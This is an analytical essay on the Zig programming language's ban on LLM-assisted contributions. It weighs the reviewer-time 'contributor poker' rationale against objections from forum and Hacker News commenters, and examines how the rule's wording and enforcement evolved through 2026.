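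This is his second argument in practice, except that he looks at the PRs before deciding. He treats the diagnosis as the valuable part and the code as optional. He makes little use of his first argument. He thanked the twelve for "helping out with (or spending tokens on)" the release, and did not discuss whether any of them might become a trusted contributor. He had praised Cro's reasons for Zig's ban but never said that his own projects should have one, so this isn't a change of mind. But the release shows that a maintainer who isn't trying to recruit anyone can benefit from LLM users' work.

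He attributes the light workload mainly to triage. He uses Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help pick out the most useful fixes before he spends time on them. This matters because the case for banning LLM-based patches, rather than giving them lower priority, depended on good ones taking a long time to find. If triage cuts the time it takes to recognise a worthless patch from an hour to five minutes, the reviewer can discard twelve for every good one, instead of one, and still do as well as with ordinary newcomers.

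Those numbers depend on the triage model rarely rejecting a good patch or letting a bad one through. That may be easier to achieve for a command-line tool than for a compiler whose language is still changing. Zig's team would also have to be willing to let an LLM sort its queue.

### Hashimoto's money and De Deyne's exception

Mitchell Hashimoto, another heavy user of AI, praised Cro's post when he announced on 21 June 2026 that his family had pledged $400,000 to the foundation over two years. He wrote that he deeply respected the project's approach to maintainership and community, and named the post as an example. He believes the philosophy behind it continues to attract and develop some of the most talented people in open source.

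He also wrote that he uses AI heavily and that his opinions "don't fully align" with the foundation's approach, though he did not say how they differ. He is frustrated with what AI has done to open source and has built Vouch, his own system for screening contributors. He most warmly defended Zig's freedom to be "weird and different" and to set boundaries that will not make sense to everyone, a position he could hold even if he thought the ban was a mistake.

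The pledge is good evidence that the ban did not drive away the foundation's most important individual donor, and weaker evidence that Cro is right. Hashimoto had first pledged money in 2024, and he credits Zig with making Ghostty possible, so he had reasons to give that had nothing to do with LLMs. His remark about talent linked to the foundation's announcement of its five new core team members. Their success supports investing in contributors, but it doesn't show how the project would have fared if it had invested in LLM users as well.

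De Deyne approved of the ban more narrowly. He does not think an anti-LLM policy makes sense for most projects, but he finds it an interesting fit for a programming language, where changes need "considerate intent and deep knowledge". Deep knowledge does make contributor poker more rewarding, because someone who has acquired it is hard to replace and a reviewer can't safely skim a stranger's patch. But De Deyne's argument depends on the kind of software, whereas Cro's depends on how many PRs are waiting for review. A young language with three contributors and no backlog would qualify for a ban only under De Deyne's argument. A popular photo gallery with hundreds of PRs waiting could easily qualify only under Cro's.

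## Objections from readers, and Cro's replies

Most of the people who replied to Cro's post on Ziggit, the Zig users' forum, agreed with him. The main exception was wbrian, who doubted that the ban made sense but did not ask Zig to drop it. Cro himself replied to wbrian. Many more critics commented on Hacker News, where the discussion had 415 comments, according to Arthur's blog post about the dispute, *The Person, Not the Cards*.

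Some critics dispute the prediction claim, that newcomers who use LLMs are less likely to become trusted contributors. Others dispute the learning claim, that LLM use keeps newcomers from learning through review. Still others could accept that LLM users should wait longer for a review, but not that Zig should refuse their work.

### Care rather than tools

wbrian argued that contributors either take the time to make their work valuable and respect the maintainers' time, or they don't, and that their tools have nothing to do with it. If so, Zig should turn away careless people and ignore how they wrote the code.

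Cro answered that when the team first sees a PR, it doesn't know which kind of person it is dealing with, and that LLM use at least correlates with a lower chance of the contributor becoming trusted. This is compatible with the view that care is what counts. Similarly, a car insurer that can't watch a 19-year-old drive can charge him more without believing he is reckless.

LLMs have also made it harder to tell from a PR how much care the contributor took. Arthur put this in terms of Cro's analogy: "the cards have stopped indexing the player." Thorough tests and clear comments used to take hours, so a first PR with both probably came from someone who had worked carefully on it. An LLM can now add them in a minute.

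Cro's answer is weaker if reviewers can screen newcomers without penalising careful LLM users. A Ziggit member suggested a way to do this in an earlier thread, *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*. Under this proposal, Zig would refuse large features from anyone it did not yet trust, whether or not an LLM had written them, and accept bigger PRs as a contributor built a track record.

The size limit would have excluded the 10,000-line first PRs, and CI already catches code that does not compile. Neither measure catches PRs that looked fine but whose authors then relayed an LLM's answers. The member who proposed the limit did not think it was enough. They also wanted contributors to disclose any LLM use, and thought an outright ban might be the only option for a project as popular as Zig.

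wbrian is right about what makes a good contributor, but a first PR is no longer a very good way to identify one. A size limit would solve part of Zig's problem without excluding anyone for their tools. The rest comes from people who can't explain their own code, and reviewers can usually find that out by asking about it.

### How much LLM use counts

wbrian also found the ban vague. Did it cover only code that an LLM had written, or also code that an LLM had checked, or code that someone wrote by hand after discussing ideas with one? Ziggit's moderators had trouble with the same question when one of them suggested that people who show their projects on the forum should disclose LLM use. In *Ziggit and Large Language Models*, another moderator objected that nobody knew where "used an LLM" began. It could mean asking a chatbot one question, generating a few tests or letting an agent write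 everything.

Cro told wbrian that contributors could do whatever they wanted while thinking a problem through, but must not present an LLM's output as an authority, as advice worth following or as their own opinion. He added that the safest course was not to use LLMs at all when contributing to Zig. The project has since written a stricter rule.

The vagueness is a bigger problem for the prediction claim than wbrian suggested. Cro's evidence comes from PRs in which an LLM had written the code, the author's replies or both. We can infer very little from it about a newcomer who asks an LLM where the compiler checks types, reads that part of the source and writes the patch by hand. Using an LLM this way may not correlate with failing to become trusted.

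blue (2026), in *The Zig project is going nowhere*, objected to the policy on these grounds in October. The essay, on the site ByteCode News, contrasts people who fill a PR with a thousand lines of AI code that nobody has checked with people who ask an assistant to explain a piece of the compiler they don't know, or to help them track down and fix a bug. blue complains that Zig makes little effort to tell them apart and so excludes legitimate engineering work. This is one person's opinion, and part of a wider attack on how Zig is run that begins with its frequent breaking changes. blue does grant that nobody wants to review garbage.

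The best defence of a total ban here is that it saves tired reviewers from arguments. If Zig allowed "light" use, they would have to decide what counted as light, and contributors who had gone too far could dispute the decision. But this defence doesn't show that someone who asked an LLM for directions is a bad bet, so blue's distinction still holds on that point.

### Whether reviewers can detect it

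In the earlier Ziggit thread, one member called the ban misguided because there was "literally no way to enforce it". They argued that someone who knows the subject can use an LLM to produce good code with none of the usual signs of AI use. Cro wrote in his post that people who say this "have completely missed the point of this policy", but readers have to infer why from the rest of his argument.

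The ban seems to be useful even if some LLM-generated code gets through, because contributor poker only requires reviewers to make better bets, and a rough signal is enough for that. Someone in the earlier thread compared the ban to killing 99% of germs and said that the remaining ones "deserve to be there".

Suppose 100 newcomers each send a first PR. Sixty did not use an LLM and each have a 10% chance of becoming trusted, while the other forty used one and each have a 2% chance. Reviewers spot 28 of the forty and wrongly suspect six of the sixty. They close those 34 PRs, leaving 66, of which 54 are from people who did not use an LLM. With the values used earlier, reviewing 20 of the remaining PRs at random would return about 242 hours, compared with 172 without screening and 300 with perfect screening. Reviewers who miss almost a third of the LLM users would therefore still recover more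 than half of the 128 hours lost without screening.

Rejecting PRs for LLM use saves time only if reviewers become suspicious early. According to Cro, the team recognised the plausible-looking PRs in follow-up discussions, after somebody had read the code. PRs that are obviously LLM-generated at a glance are usually bad enough to reject anyway. Much of the ban's benefit must therefore come from people who read it and either work without an LLM or don't submit a PR.

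#### Who obeys and who doesn't

The people the ban deters are those who are honest about using LLMs. One reader in the Hacker News discussion, who described their LLM use as somewhere between proofreading and letting an agent write everything, said they would not contribute to Zig because they respected its developers too much to send them something they might find disgusting. Another said that other projects had accepted half a dozen of their LLM-generated PRs and that they had prompts for making such PRs hard to recognise, though for big projects opposed to LLMs they kept their own fork. CaptainFever, a commenter in *The Zig project's rationale for their anti-AI contribution policy*, went further and called it "the most ethical thing" to ignore such policies and disclose nothing.

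A ban that reviewers can't fully enforce therefore turns away honest LLM users more reliably than dishonest ones. This is a problem for a policy meant to find people the core team can trust. Cro said in the Ziggit thread that he had seen plenty of people lie about using AI, and that lying was worse than sending LLM output. But people have more reason to lie when the truth means rejection. The Ziggit moderator who opposed a disclosure rule said they had not seen a problem with dishonesty about LLMs on the forum, where the moderators were discussing how to organise posts about AI agents, not whether to ban them. Forum members and strangers sending PRs are different groups, so this is only weak evidence that a ban encourages lying.

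One Ziggit member expected contributors who lie about using AI to slip up eventually, as cheats in competitive video games often do in front of an audience. Some will, but nobody knows how many go undetected, in video games or in Zig.

If an undetected LLM user answers questions well and fixes their own mistakes for a year, the project has gained a contributor and the prediction was wrong about them. Their success doesn't harm Zig the way an undetected cheat harms a tournament. But if the team finds out later, it has to wonder what else the person concealed.

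#### Suspicion of honest people

wbrian's better point was about the people reviewers suspect wrongly. In practice, wbrian wrote, a reviewer starts to worry about certain punctuation, tests that are a bit too exhaustive and comments that are a little too articulate. Two of those three used to be signs of a careful programmer.

An exchange on Hacker News showed how hard it can be to tell whether an LLM wrote something. One commenter was certain that another's comment was written by an LLM or by someone who reads too much LLM output. The other replied that they had never used an LLM to write, and invited people to compare the comment with their posts from before LLMs existed.

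In the example of 100 newcomers, reviewers wrongly suspected six of using AI. These mistakes barely hurt Zig, because 66 other PRs are waiting and the team can review only 20. But the six newcomers have their PRs rejected, are implicitly accused of lying and, given how Zig punishes violations, may be excluded from the repository. Contributor poker therefore gives the project little reason to keep such mistakes rare. Fairness is a reason to do so, but Cro doesn't say in his Ziggit replies what an honest contributor should do if the team gets it wrong.

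Cro is right that detection need not be perfect. The objection still holds, but only for honest people whom reviewers suspect of using LLMs and honest LLM users who stay away because of the ban.

### LLMs and thinking for oneself

wbrian brought up Stack Overflow to dispute Cro's description of LLMs as "inherently" tools for offloading thought. "Inherently" is hard to defend, and Cro's own concession about mature engineers weakens it. But Stack Overflow is not a very close comparison. An answer there concerns somebody else's program, so a newcomer who copies it into Zig has to work out where it goes and what to change. A coding agent can read Zig's source, fit the patch to it and then draft an answer to the reviewer. A newcomer who uses one can still think about each step, but can also submit a PR without doing so.

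Cro's argument depends on the milder claim he made in the same reply, that LLM use tends to weaken a person's insight into a problem. Some experienced LLM users on Hacker News would agree. After a year with Claude Code, one reported remembering their instructions and the code they had reviewed, but not having a detailed picture of how the program worked. When asked about it, they would check and find that the program didn't match what they had thought. Another, with decades of experience, sets aside one day a week to make changes by hand to keep up with their own code.

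A Ziggit member suggested why this might happen, citing an article by the writer Cory Doctorow on "process knowledge", the many small things people learn by doing a job every day and usually don't write down. A newcomer who spends an afternoon working out why a compiler test fails picks up some of this knowledge, even if the fix is one line. If an LLM finds the fix in a minute, the newcomer saves time but may not gain that knowledge.

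These accounts come from a handful of people who noticed a change in themselves, so they make Cro's milder claim plausible but don't show how common the effect is. These people were also already programmers. Arthur reports a commenter who compared AI to a screen reader or a robotic exoskeleton, a tool that lets people contribute when they otherwise couldn't. Without an LLM, those people might not learn at all.

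Arthur considered this the unresolved argument against the ban and noted that Cro's post doesn't address it. Cro's replies on Ziggit don't either. He could say, correctly, that Zig has more newcomers than it can help. But someone who uses an LLM because a disability makes typing painful has a reason unrelated to carelessness, so a correlation among people who wanted a quick patch is poor evidence about them. The prediction claim may not hold for this group.

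Even if wbrian is right about the learning claim, Cro can still rely on the prediction claim for most newcomers.

### Skilled developers who use LLMs

Hacker News user darkstarsys, who has more than forty years of experience and uses AI heavily in open-source work, called valuing contributors over their contributions an excellent policy but thought the ban was the wrong way to do it. They predicted that excluding everyone who uses the latest tools would doom Zig to a small "artisanal" pool of contributors.

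Cro replied on Ziggit that the team doesn't have "the luxury" of finding out who the good LLM users are while more promising bets pile up. The strength of this reply depends on how long it takes to find out.

Looking up a seasoned developer may take ten minutes, because much of their work is public. Suppose a reviewer looks up each LLM user before reading any code and eventually finds one who has maintained a compiler for a decade. If she has a 30% chance of becoming a trusted contributor, a five-hour review of her PR returns 0.30 × 200 − 5 = 55 hours, nearly four times the figure for an ordinary newcomer. Even if the reviewer had to spend ten hours looking up sixty people to find her, the net gain would be 45 hours for fifteen hours of work, or three per hour, the same as for ordinary newcomers. The 30% is invented, and a public record is easier to pad than it used to be. Still, Cro's argument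 about the time spent searching is much weaker for people with a long history than for strangers.

Cro's better reply would be that someone who knows how compilers work can write the patch without an LLM, and that the only difference is that it takes her longer. If she is willing to do that, Zig still gains a contributor. The project loses the skilled people who won't work that way or can't spare the hours, and neither Cro nor his critics know how many there are.

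#### Using AI to review

Another commenter, jillesvangurp, accepted Cro's rationale but thought Cro drew the wrong conclusion from it, arguing that if manual review is the bottleneck, projects should automate more of it. AI could reject PRs that obviously break the guidelines, and people with good reputations could move up the queue. This would make good LLM-based PRs easier to find, much as Willison's triage does for his own project.

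A reader replied that reviews are also where people discuss where a project is heading and how to get there. That is a good reason for the core team not to hand over the whole conversation, since it can't come to trust someone it never talks to, but it is a weak objection to automating the first sorting, which is all that jillesvangurp's proposal needs. Sorting the queue by reputation would also put people with no public record at a disadvantage, with or without an LLM. Cro told the Ziggit thread that it would be a bad sign if Zig stopped being open to newcomers and relied entirely on people it already knew to be trustworthy.

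#### The next generation

Arthur also relays the longer-term objection that the next generation of programmers will grow up with AI assistance and none of them will ever contribute to Zig. If so, the policy might help Zig gain valuable contributors for a while but eventually leave it without new ones.

"None" is too strong, because people who use LLMs at work can put them aside for a hobby. But the objection identifies two ways Cro's argument could stop applying. If nearly every programmer comes to use an LLM, a reviewer will learn very little from knowing that a particular newcomer uses one. And if fewer people are willing to work without one, the pull request queue will shrink until the core team has review hours to spare, and turning away even a moderately promising contributor will then be a loss.

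Cro expects to adjust the policy as the team learns more, so he could answer that Zig will change course if newcomers become scarce. A Hacker News reader who knows ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose community has dwindled, wrote that by then it may be too late to recover by admitting LLM users. Trust takes time to build, so a shortage of newcomers in one year would become a shortage of reviewers some years later. Zig, whose autumn 2026 release had 206 contributors, shows no sign of this yet.

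### An exemption for trusted contributors

The last poster in the Ziggit thread proposed a compromise. Everyone would start as a regular contributor, subject to the ban. Maintainers could promote people who had proved themselves to trusted contributors, who would be free to use AI, and could demote or ban anyone who abused it. The poster argued that this would keep standards high for first contributions, let good contributors work as they liked, and give newcomers an extra reason to write excellent code. Cro had answered several earlier objections in the thread, but nobody had answered this one by 26 May 2026.

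The proposed exemption fits contributor poker well, because the team no longer has to bet on people it already knows. Hacker News commenter gorgoiler even assumed that the ban covered only newcomers, since its purpose was to nurture them. The exemption might also improve Zig's code. Another commenter, lukaslalinsky, had recently found many copy-and-paste errors and wished the Zig team would give its more mundane tasks to a good LLM.

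There are objections to it, though not all of them are equally good:

- **Fairness.** gorgoiler doubted that a policy could be selective and fair at the same time. But Zig is selective already. Only the core team can merge PRs, and nobody seems to think a newcomer should have that power.
- **Volume.** Suppose a trusted contributor sends two PRs a month that take three hours each to review. If an LLM helps them send six, the core team has to find another twelve hours, more than it would take to review two newcomers. Zig could deal with this by limiting the number of PRs, without forbidding the tool.
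- **What the trust was based on.** The team came to trust these people by watching how they reasoned about code they had written themselves. Checking an LLM's code is a different skill, and the Hacker News users who lost track of their own programs were experienced too. This is the most serious objection, but it relies on the learning claim, not the prediction claim.

In the earlier Ziggit thread, someone responded to the idea of accepting larger PRs from people with a good record by warning about XZ, a compression library widely used on Linux. In 2024 it emerged that a contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent years earning a place as co-maintainer and had then hidden a backdoor in the library. A member pointed out that the attack relied on pressure on the existing maintainer, possibly from fake accounts, as well as on reputation. The warning applies to the exemption, but equally to contributor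 poker as Zig now practises it, since a patient attacker can write code by hand. Another member saw no alternative to trust except "unhealthy paranoia".

Cro suggested that there might be other reasons to keep the rule for everyone. He wrote on Ziggit that AI was controversial in several ways and that, even if circumstances changed, the team would still have to decide what to allow. The team had not discussed this in detail, because the shortage of reviewers was reason enough to refuse AI contributions.

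Other people did suggest reasons to include trusted contributors in the ban. A Ziggit member worried about licensing, because companies have trained LLMs on code whose licences require anyone who reuses it to share their own code on the same terms. If a court decided that this requirement extended to LLM output, Zig would have the same problem whether the code came from a stranger or a core team member. On the Haskell forum, someone asked the maintainer who had praised LLM-assisted contributions whether the benefits outweighed the harm to everyone else. A few days earlier, bot traffic had crashed the server that hosts the main Haskell compiler. That harm is real, but forbidding a few trusted people to use an LLM would do little to reduce it. The licensing worry is a better reason to include them in the ban, and it doesn't depend on whether they are good bets.

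## How Zig words and enforces the ban

When wbrian called the ban vague, Cro could only describe how he would apply it, because the written rule was three lines long. About a month later, Zig had a more detailed rule. It forbids most of what wbrian had asked about, including using an LLM to look for faults in code. Several of its clauses have little to do with contributor poker.

### From three lines to seven clauses

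The ban dates from 2 October 2025 at the latest. Kelley last edited the surviving copy of Zig's contributor guide that day, but it was the page's 23rd revision, so he may have added the ban earlier. The day before, in *these documents belong elsewhere* (2025), he removed the code of conduct from the code repository, saying it belonged on the website. The code of conduct had a long list of unacceptable behaviour but did not mention LLMs.

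The penalty seems to be about as old as the rule. An undated notice on Ziggit, *PSA*, told people who used LLMs for issues, PRs or comments that they were "almost certainly going to get banned". It referred to Zig's repository on GitHub, so it must predate the move to Codeberg on 26 November 2025. In the Zig Software Foundation's announcement of that move, Kelley linked to three violations of the policy.

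The longer text probably appeared in May 2026. Willison quoted the three-line version on 30 April, and at the end of May *Zig President Says AI Coding Contributions Are ‘Invariably Garbage’* (2026), a Business Insider article, described a rule that also covered paraphrasing, editing, brainstorming and debugging. Around the same time, the Mastodon user campuscodi posted that Zig "has updated its code of conduct" to ban almost anything involving AI.

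The date isn't certain, because Zig has also kept a short version. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such bans, found the line "No LLMs for patches / pull requests" in Zig's README, the project's introductory page, on 12 October 2026. Nine days later, blue complained about the longer text, treating it as the current policy. A newcomer who reads only the README line will know not to send LLM-written code, but won't know that the longer text also requires them to leave their spelling mistakes uncorrected.

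The July 2026 copy of Zig's Code of Conduct has seven clauses on LLMs. The table compares what they cover with the April wording and gives a judgement on how well contributor poker explains each restriction. "Unclear" means a strict reader could find the restriction in a broad phrase such as "No LLMs for issues", but a contributor could reasonably have missed it.

| Activity | April rule covers it | July rule covers it | Contributor poker explains it |
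|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting code that an LLM wrote | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Answering a reviewer with an LLM's reply | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Rewording an LLM's reply | Unclear | Yes | Well |
| Sharing ideas from brainstorming with an LLM | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Translating a comment with an LLM | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Correcting spelling or grammar with an LLM | Unclear | Yes | Poorly |
| Finding bugs with an LLM | Unclear | Yes | Poorly |
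| Talking about the use of chatbot services | No | Yes | Not at all |

### Replies, ideas and translations

Reviewers need to know whether a newcomer understands the code, and they can learn very little about that from an LLM's reply, even a reworded one. In the *Zig 2026* interview, Kelley said that contributors had stopped pasting LLM text directly, because it was too obvious, and had begun rewriting it or telling the LLM to sound human. The clause on paraphrasing forbids this.

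The brainstorming clause is harder to judge. It applies even to people who write every word themselves, and under the code a comment on the issue tracker is also unwelcome if a chatbot advised on it. Contributor poker supports this when the LLM has supplied the judgement that the reviewer is trying to assess. Say a contributor asks an LLM for three ways to make a function faster, then tells the reviewer that the second looks best. The reviewer may credit her with an idea she couldn't have come up with. But the clause applies equally if she measures all three, finds that the second fails on large inputs and explains why, even though that shows the kind of thinking Cro looks for.

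The short rule already covered translation. When people post in their own language, the reviewer has their actual words and can check them if a translated sentence seems odd. An LLM asked to translate a confused explanation may turn it into a clear one, hiding the confusion the reviewer needs to see. But every reader then has to translate the post, and the project is short of readers' time.

The Ziggit forum, which has its own moderators and rules, made the opposite choice. Its original policy, Ziggit LLM/AI Policy, bans AI answers but permits "rote translation", since the moderators didn't want to exclude people who can't write in English. The difference makes some sense, because a forum moderator only needs to understand a post, while a code reviewer is also trying to assess the contributor.

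### Spelling, bugs and talk about chatbots

Someone who writes their own explanation of a patch and has an LLM correct the commas has done all the thinking that Cro asks for, so contributor poker is no reason to object. Banning LLM editing does make the rest of the policy easier to enforce, because a contributor whose comment sounds machine-written can't claim to have used the LLM only for grammar. But it also puts people who struggle with spelling at a disadvantage, and posting in their native language won't help if that is the language they struggle with.

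The bug-finding clause fits the argument even worse. If an LLM flagged a function in Zig's standard library that accepts 30 February as a valid date, the user could write a three-line test and see it fail. A maintainer could then run the same test in a minute. The maintainer wouldn't have to trust the user, so it wouldn't matter whether the user ever became a trusted contributor. The report would be useful on its own, so in the earlier model m is positive and c is tiny.

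An LLM can also produce plausible bug reports much faster than a small team can check them, and not all will come with a test. Kelley seems to prefer bugs that people find by using Zig. In his contributor guide, he encouraged people to use it for a project of their own, because this always turns up bugs and each comes with a real-world motivation. A fault that an LLM finds by reading the source may never have affected anyone. With issues already taking more than a year to close on average, it would be sensible to put those reports last or to refuse any that lack a failing test, but Zig refuses them all. Open Source Says No quotes a similar rule from stb, a collection of small C and C++ libraries, against bug reports that AI has analysed.

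The clause is most troubling when applied to security flaws. The code of conduct governs only Zig's Codeberg organisation, IRC channel and development chat, so Zig can't stop anyone from searching for flaws elsewhere, though campuscodi took the clause to be a ban on vulnerability research. But the code makes no exception for serious flaws found with an LLM, so someone who finds one can't report it in those places without breaking the rule or hiding how they found it. If they obey and say nothing, Zig's users remain exposed.

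The clause against talking about chatbot services is a rule about staying on topic. Zig's spaces are for technical work on Zig, and the same document lists off-topic discussion as unacceptable, especially on sensitive subjects. A moderator who has seen arguments about AI take over a bug report might well want such a rule. An awkward side effect is that a contributor who volunteers that an LLM helped with part of a patch has arguably broken this clause too.

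### A house rule

These clauses are easier to understand as a house rule. Willison quoted a statement by Kelley on 30 April that compared LLM users to smokers, whose smell is obvious to everyone who doesn't smoke. Kelley ended by saying he was not telling people not to smoke, "but I am telling you not to smoke in my house". This objection applies regardless of how a contributor is likely to turn out, so it covers spelling correction and talk about chatbots as well as code, and core team members as well as strangers.

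In October 2025, Zig's LLM rule was in the guide to contributing, next to instructions for building the compiler. By July 2026, it had moved to the code of conduct, above the section on harassment and insults. Under the contributor poker argument, LLM use is evidence about a newcomer's prospects, which a reviewer can set aside given better evidence. Putting the rule in the code of conduct makes LLM use misbehaviour, regardless of the quality of the work.

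A commenter in Ziggit's *AI/LLM Policy Updates* gave another reason for keeping LLMs out of Zig's code. The forum had started asking people who present their projects to add one tag if they had used AI and another, "llm-deps", if they knew AI had been used in a component they relied on. The commenter wrote that if Zig itself used LLMs, every Zig project would need the second tag, whereas an AI-free Zig lets its users choose whether their projects involve AI. Another member replied that it was already too late, because Zig uses LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, for release builds, and LLVM accepts LLM-assisted changes. The first commenter answered that Zig wouldn't depend on LLVM forever.

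The argument about users' freedom applies to trusted contributors, whereas contributor poker barely does, and it would hold even if Zig had no backlog. But it concerns only code that ends up in Zig. It doesn't cover a bug that an LLM finds and a human fixes by hand, because the fix adds no LLM code to the compiler. The commenter also said this wasn't the full reasoning behind the policy.

### Language proposals need a champion

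The code of conduct contains another restriction on newcomers, unrelated to AI. People outside the core team may not file proposals to change the Zig language. They have to persuade a core team member to file and champion the proposal, and any member may refuse. Zig's stated reason is similar to Cro's argument: it isn't interested in "drive-by" suggestions.

Contributor poker explains this rule well. A proposal takes an evening to write but can take weeks to evaluate, and its author may be gone by the time somebody has to implement it. A champion has to be convinced first and then stays responsible for the proposal. When the Zig Software Foundation announced five new core team members in June 2026, it said that they too were welcome to make or champion proposals, which gave newcomers five more people to try to convince.

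The champion rule also works without anyone detecting LLM use. A person with a bad idea doesn't get past the first conversation, whether or not the idea came from a chatbot. Zig could use the same method for very large first PRs by asking the author to find a core team member who wants the feature before sending 10,000 lines.

Requiring a champion before review would be a poor rule for small fixes. A newcomer whose first PR adds a missing check has no relationship with anyone on the team, and the review is supposed to start one. Under this rule, Zig would mostly receive PRs from people the team already knew. Core team members would also spend their time answering requests for support instead of reading code.

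### What happens to people who break the rule

Cro wrote on Ziggit that the team closes a PR and bans its author from the repository if it suspects the author of using an LLM to generate code or to argue about the problem. Passing off an LLM's output as one's own opinion is "an instant ban". He did not say how many people the team had banned, or whether it had allowed any back.

Suspicion is enough for a ban, and there is no warning for a first offence. Contributor poker can explain why the team closes the PR, since another one is always waiting, but explaining the ban on its author also requires deterrence. If the worst outcome were a closed PR, people who wanted a quick contribution to their name would lose nothing by trying. A ban also spares reviewers that person's further PRs, at least until the person opens a new account.

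This makes more sense for strangers than for people the team knows. Suppose a contributor has sent good patches for a year and now has a 60% chance of becoming trusted. At the invented figure of 200 hours for a trusted contributor, their expected value to the project is 120 hours. If they let an LLM tidy the grammar of one comment, banning them would lose the project those expected hours over a small offence. The team may well be more lenient, but the written rule contains no lighter penalty, and Cro's account doesn't mention one either.

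The code of conduct has no penalty specific to LLM use. Under its enforcement section, Kelley and Cro will swiftly remove people who antagonise others or are "generally destructive". Kelley had used the same words in the version he took out of the repository in October 2025, before the document covered LLMs. The instructions for complaints are just as old. People with a complaint should write to Kelley or Cro, and may not discuss the code of conduct in Zig's own spaces or publicly accuse anyone of breaking it.

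If the team wrongly suspects a contributor, other users aren't allowed to call that person a liar in the discussion of their PR, but the contributor can't defend themselves there either. The two people who would hear an appeal are the ban's most prominent defenders. The contributor can still raise the matter on a forum with different rules, such as Ziggit.

### Cro's tolerance and the later text

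Cro was more lenient on one point than the rule that followed. He did not mind a mature engineer exploring a problem with an LLM, as long as what they then brought to the discussion was their own.

An engineer might ask an LLM how other compilers store type information, pick one of the methods it describes, check it against Zig's source, write the patch by hand and explain her choice in her own words. By Cro's account, she has taken a small risk but probably done nothing wrong, as long as the opinion is her own. Under the July text, she has broken a clause by sharing the results of brainstorming with an LLM, even though she wrote the explanation herself. If the LLM also pointed out a bug, she has broken a second clause.

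Private study is the only LLM use Cro tolerates that the code of conduct still leaves open. A contributor could ask an LLM what a piece of the compiler does and later write a patch based on her own reading of the source code. None of the seven clauses clearly forbids that, though a strict moderator might say that the patch is a result of the conversation. The code of conduct is milder than Cro about comments written with a chatbot's advice, which it calls "unwelcome" without threatening an instant ban.

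Cro's version is better for choosing contributors because it focuses on whether a person can reason about their work, which the core team has to find out anyway. The later text is clearer and easier to follow for a contributor who wants to be safe. But it treats the engineer the same as someone who pastes in a chatbot's replies, and the team would usually find out she had broken the rule only if she admitted it.

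### Kelley's interview

Kelley recorded his interview with JetBrains before version 0.16 came out in April 2026, so he was defending the three-line rule. JetBrains published the interview on 27 May, when the longer rule was either new or about to appear. According to Anderson (2026), in *Zig creator seeks 'uncompromising perfection' before blessing 1.0*, the interviewer was Vitaly Bragilevsky, who heads work on the Rust ecosystem at JetBrains.

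Kelley first criticized the quality of AI contributions, calling them "invariably garbage" and saying they had negative value because they took review time away from the team. About 200 PRs were open at the time. If each needed five hours, the invented figure used earlier, the foundation's five full-time contractors could clear them in five weeks if they did nothing else and nobody sent any more. Kelley did not say how many of the 200 involved an LLM, or whether he was counting the PRs that Zig had left open on GitHub when it moved.

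"Invariably" is too strong, and Kelley's own statements contradict it. When asked whether AI-generated work was easy to detect, he said it wasn't always, and he was sure some had got in. Reviewers must have thought those PRs were good enough to merge. He also praised Ghostty's code as very high quality, and later mentioned that Mitchell Hashimoto uses AI extensively to write it. Kelley's complaint is much more convincing as a description of what strangers had been sending to Zig.

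He then called mentorship the main point of reviewing other people's code instead of doing all the work alone. A contributor may become more valuable to Zig or join the core team, and in any case becomes a better systems programmer who can take those skills to another job. He said that people who use AI are always drive-by contributors who learn nothing and have no chance of joining the team later.

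This is considerably stronger than Cro's argument and close to Willison's restatement of it, which exaggerated what Cro had written but not what Kelley believes. Kelley relies largely on the claim about learning. He linked it to the foundation's educational mission, saying that everyone on the project is trying to get better at programming and that people who send AI-written PRs detract from that.

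Unlike a company, the charity has a mission that includes teaching, which gives Kelley an added reason to care whether contributors learn. The charity can reasonably turn down a useful patch if accepting it would teach nobody anything. But how well this supports the ban depends on whether LLM users learn from review, which can't be determined from the mission.

#### Is a total ban easier to enforce?

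Kelley's last argument was that a total ban is very easy to enforce, whereas if Zig accepted only good AI contributions, he would have to judge which ones were good.

Reviewers have to decide whether a PR is good enough to merge, no matter who or what wrote it. The ban means they also have to judge where the code came from, which Kelley admitted can be hard. It saves time only when a PR's origin is easier to see than its quality. That is true of a comment full of stock chatbot phrases, but much less so of the PRs that looked fine until someone questioned their authors. The ban does let a reviewer close a PR without explaining each fault to someone who will paste the explanation into a chatbot.

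#### His dislike of AI services

Later in the interview, Bragilevsky asked whether Kelley had tried vibe coding. He had, on a call with his friend Richard Feldman, and found the technology interesting, but he was put off because about four companies control the models. He did not want to give up programming on his own computer, with his own electricity, to pay monthly for closed-source software running on somebody else's. He had heard of people paying $300 a month and called it an "insane proposition".

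This objection is separate from the case for Zig's rule. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own laptop pays no subscription and depends on no company's servers, but Zig will still refuse their PR. A newcomer who learns nothing from review is a bad bet whether or not they pay for an expensive service. Kelley's taste in tools may well make the ban easier for him to live with, but it doesn't affect the strength of the argument about reviewers' time.

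Kelley isn't trying to keep AI companies from using Zig. When Bragilevsky pointed out that they can train their models on Zig's code while Zig refuses code from those models, Kelley agreed that this was ironic but said he had no problem with it. He regards the code as a gift without conditions.

#### What the press made of it

Most of the coverage led with the insult that AI contributions are "invariably garbage". Slashdot's *Zig Bans AI Code Contributions Because They're 'Invariably Garbage'* presents Kelley's first and weakest reason as the reason for the ban. TechSpot wrongly described the policy as a line against "non-programmers using AI to tinker with its codebase". The rule applies equally to a compiler engineer with thirty years of experience. Anderson, in the technology site The Register, gave more prominence to version 1.0 and the cost of AI services. InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview*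 (September 2026) came closer to the contributor poker argument by including the concern that automated submissions weaken social ties in open source.

### A stronger filter for newcomers

Kelley told Bragilevsky that the flood of LLM text had become relentless, and that Zig might need a stronger filter on who may send contributions. This would be a bigger change than the new wording, because anyone who follows the rules can currently send a PR.

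Cro wrote on Ziggit that the team had discussed an invite tree, in which existing participants vouch for newcomers and the project records who invited whom. If the people someone invites keep causing trouble, the project can stop accepting that person's invitations. He called Hashimoto's Vouch system a first approximation of the idea. But he expected the team would still get more PRs than it could give its full attention.

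An invite tree would let Zig judge people more directly than by the tools they use, which is what contributor poker calls for. But it would also favour newcomers who already know someone. Jakub Konka, with his record on another well-known project, would have had little trouble finding a sponsor, while a student with no contacts might have to spend months on the forum before anyone read their code. Cro wants Zig to stay open to such people.

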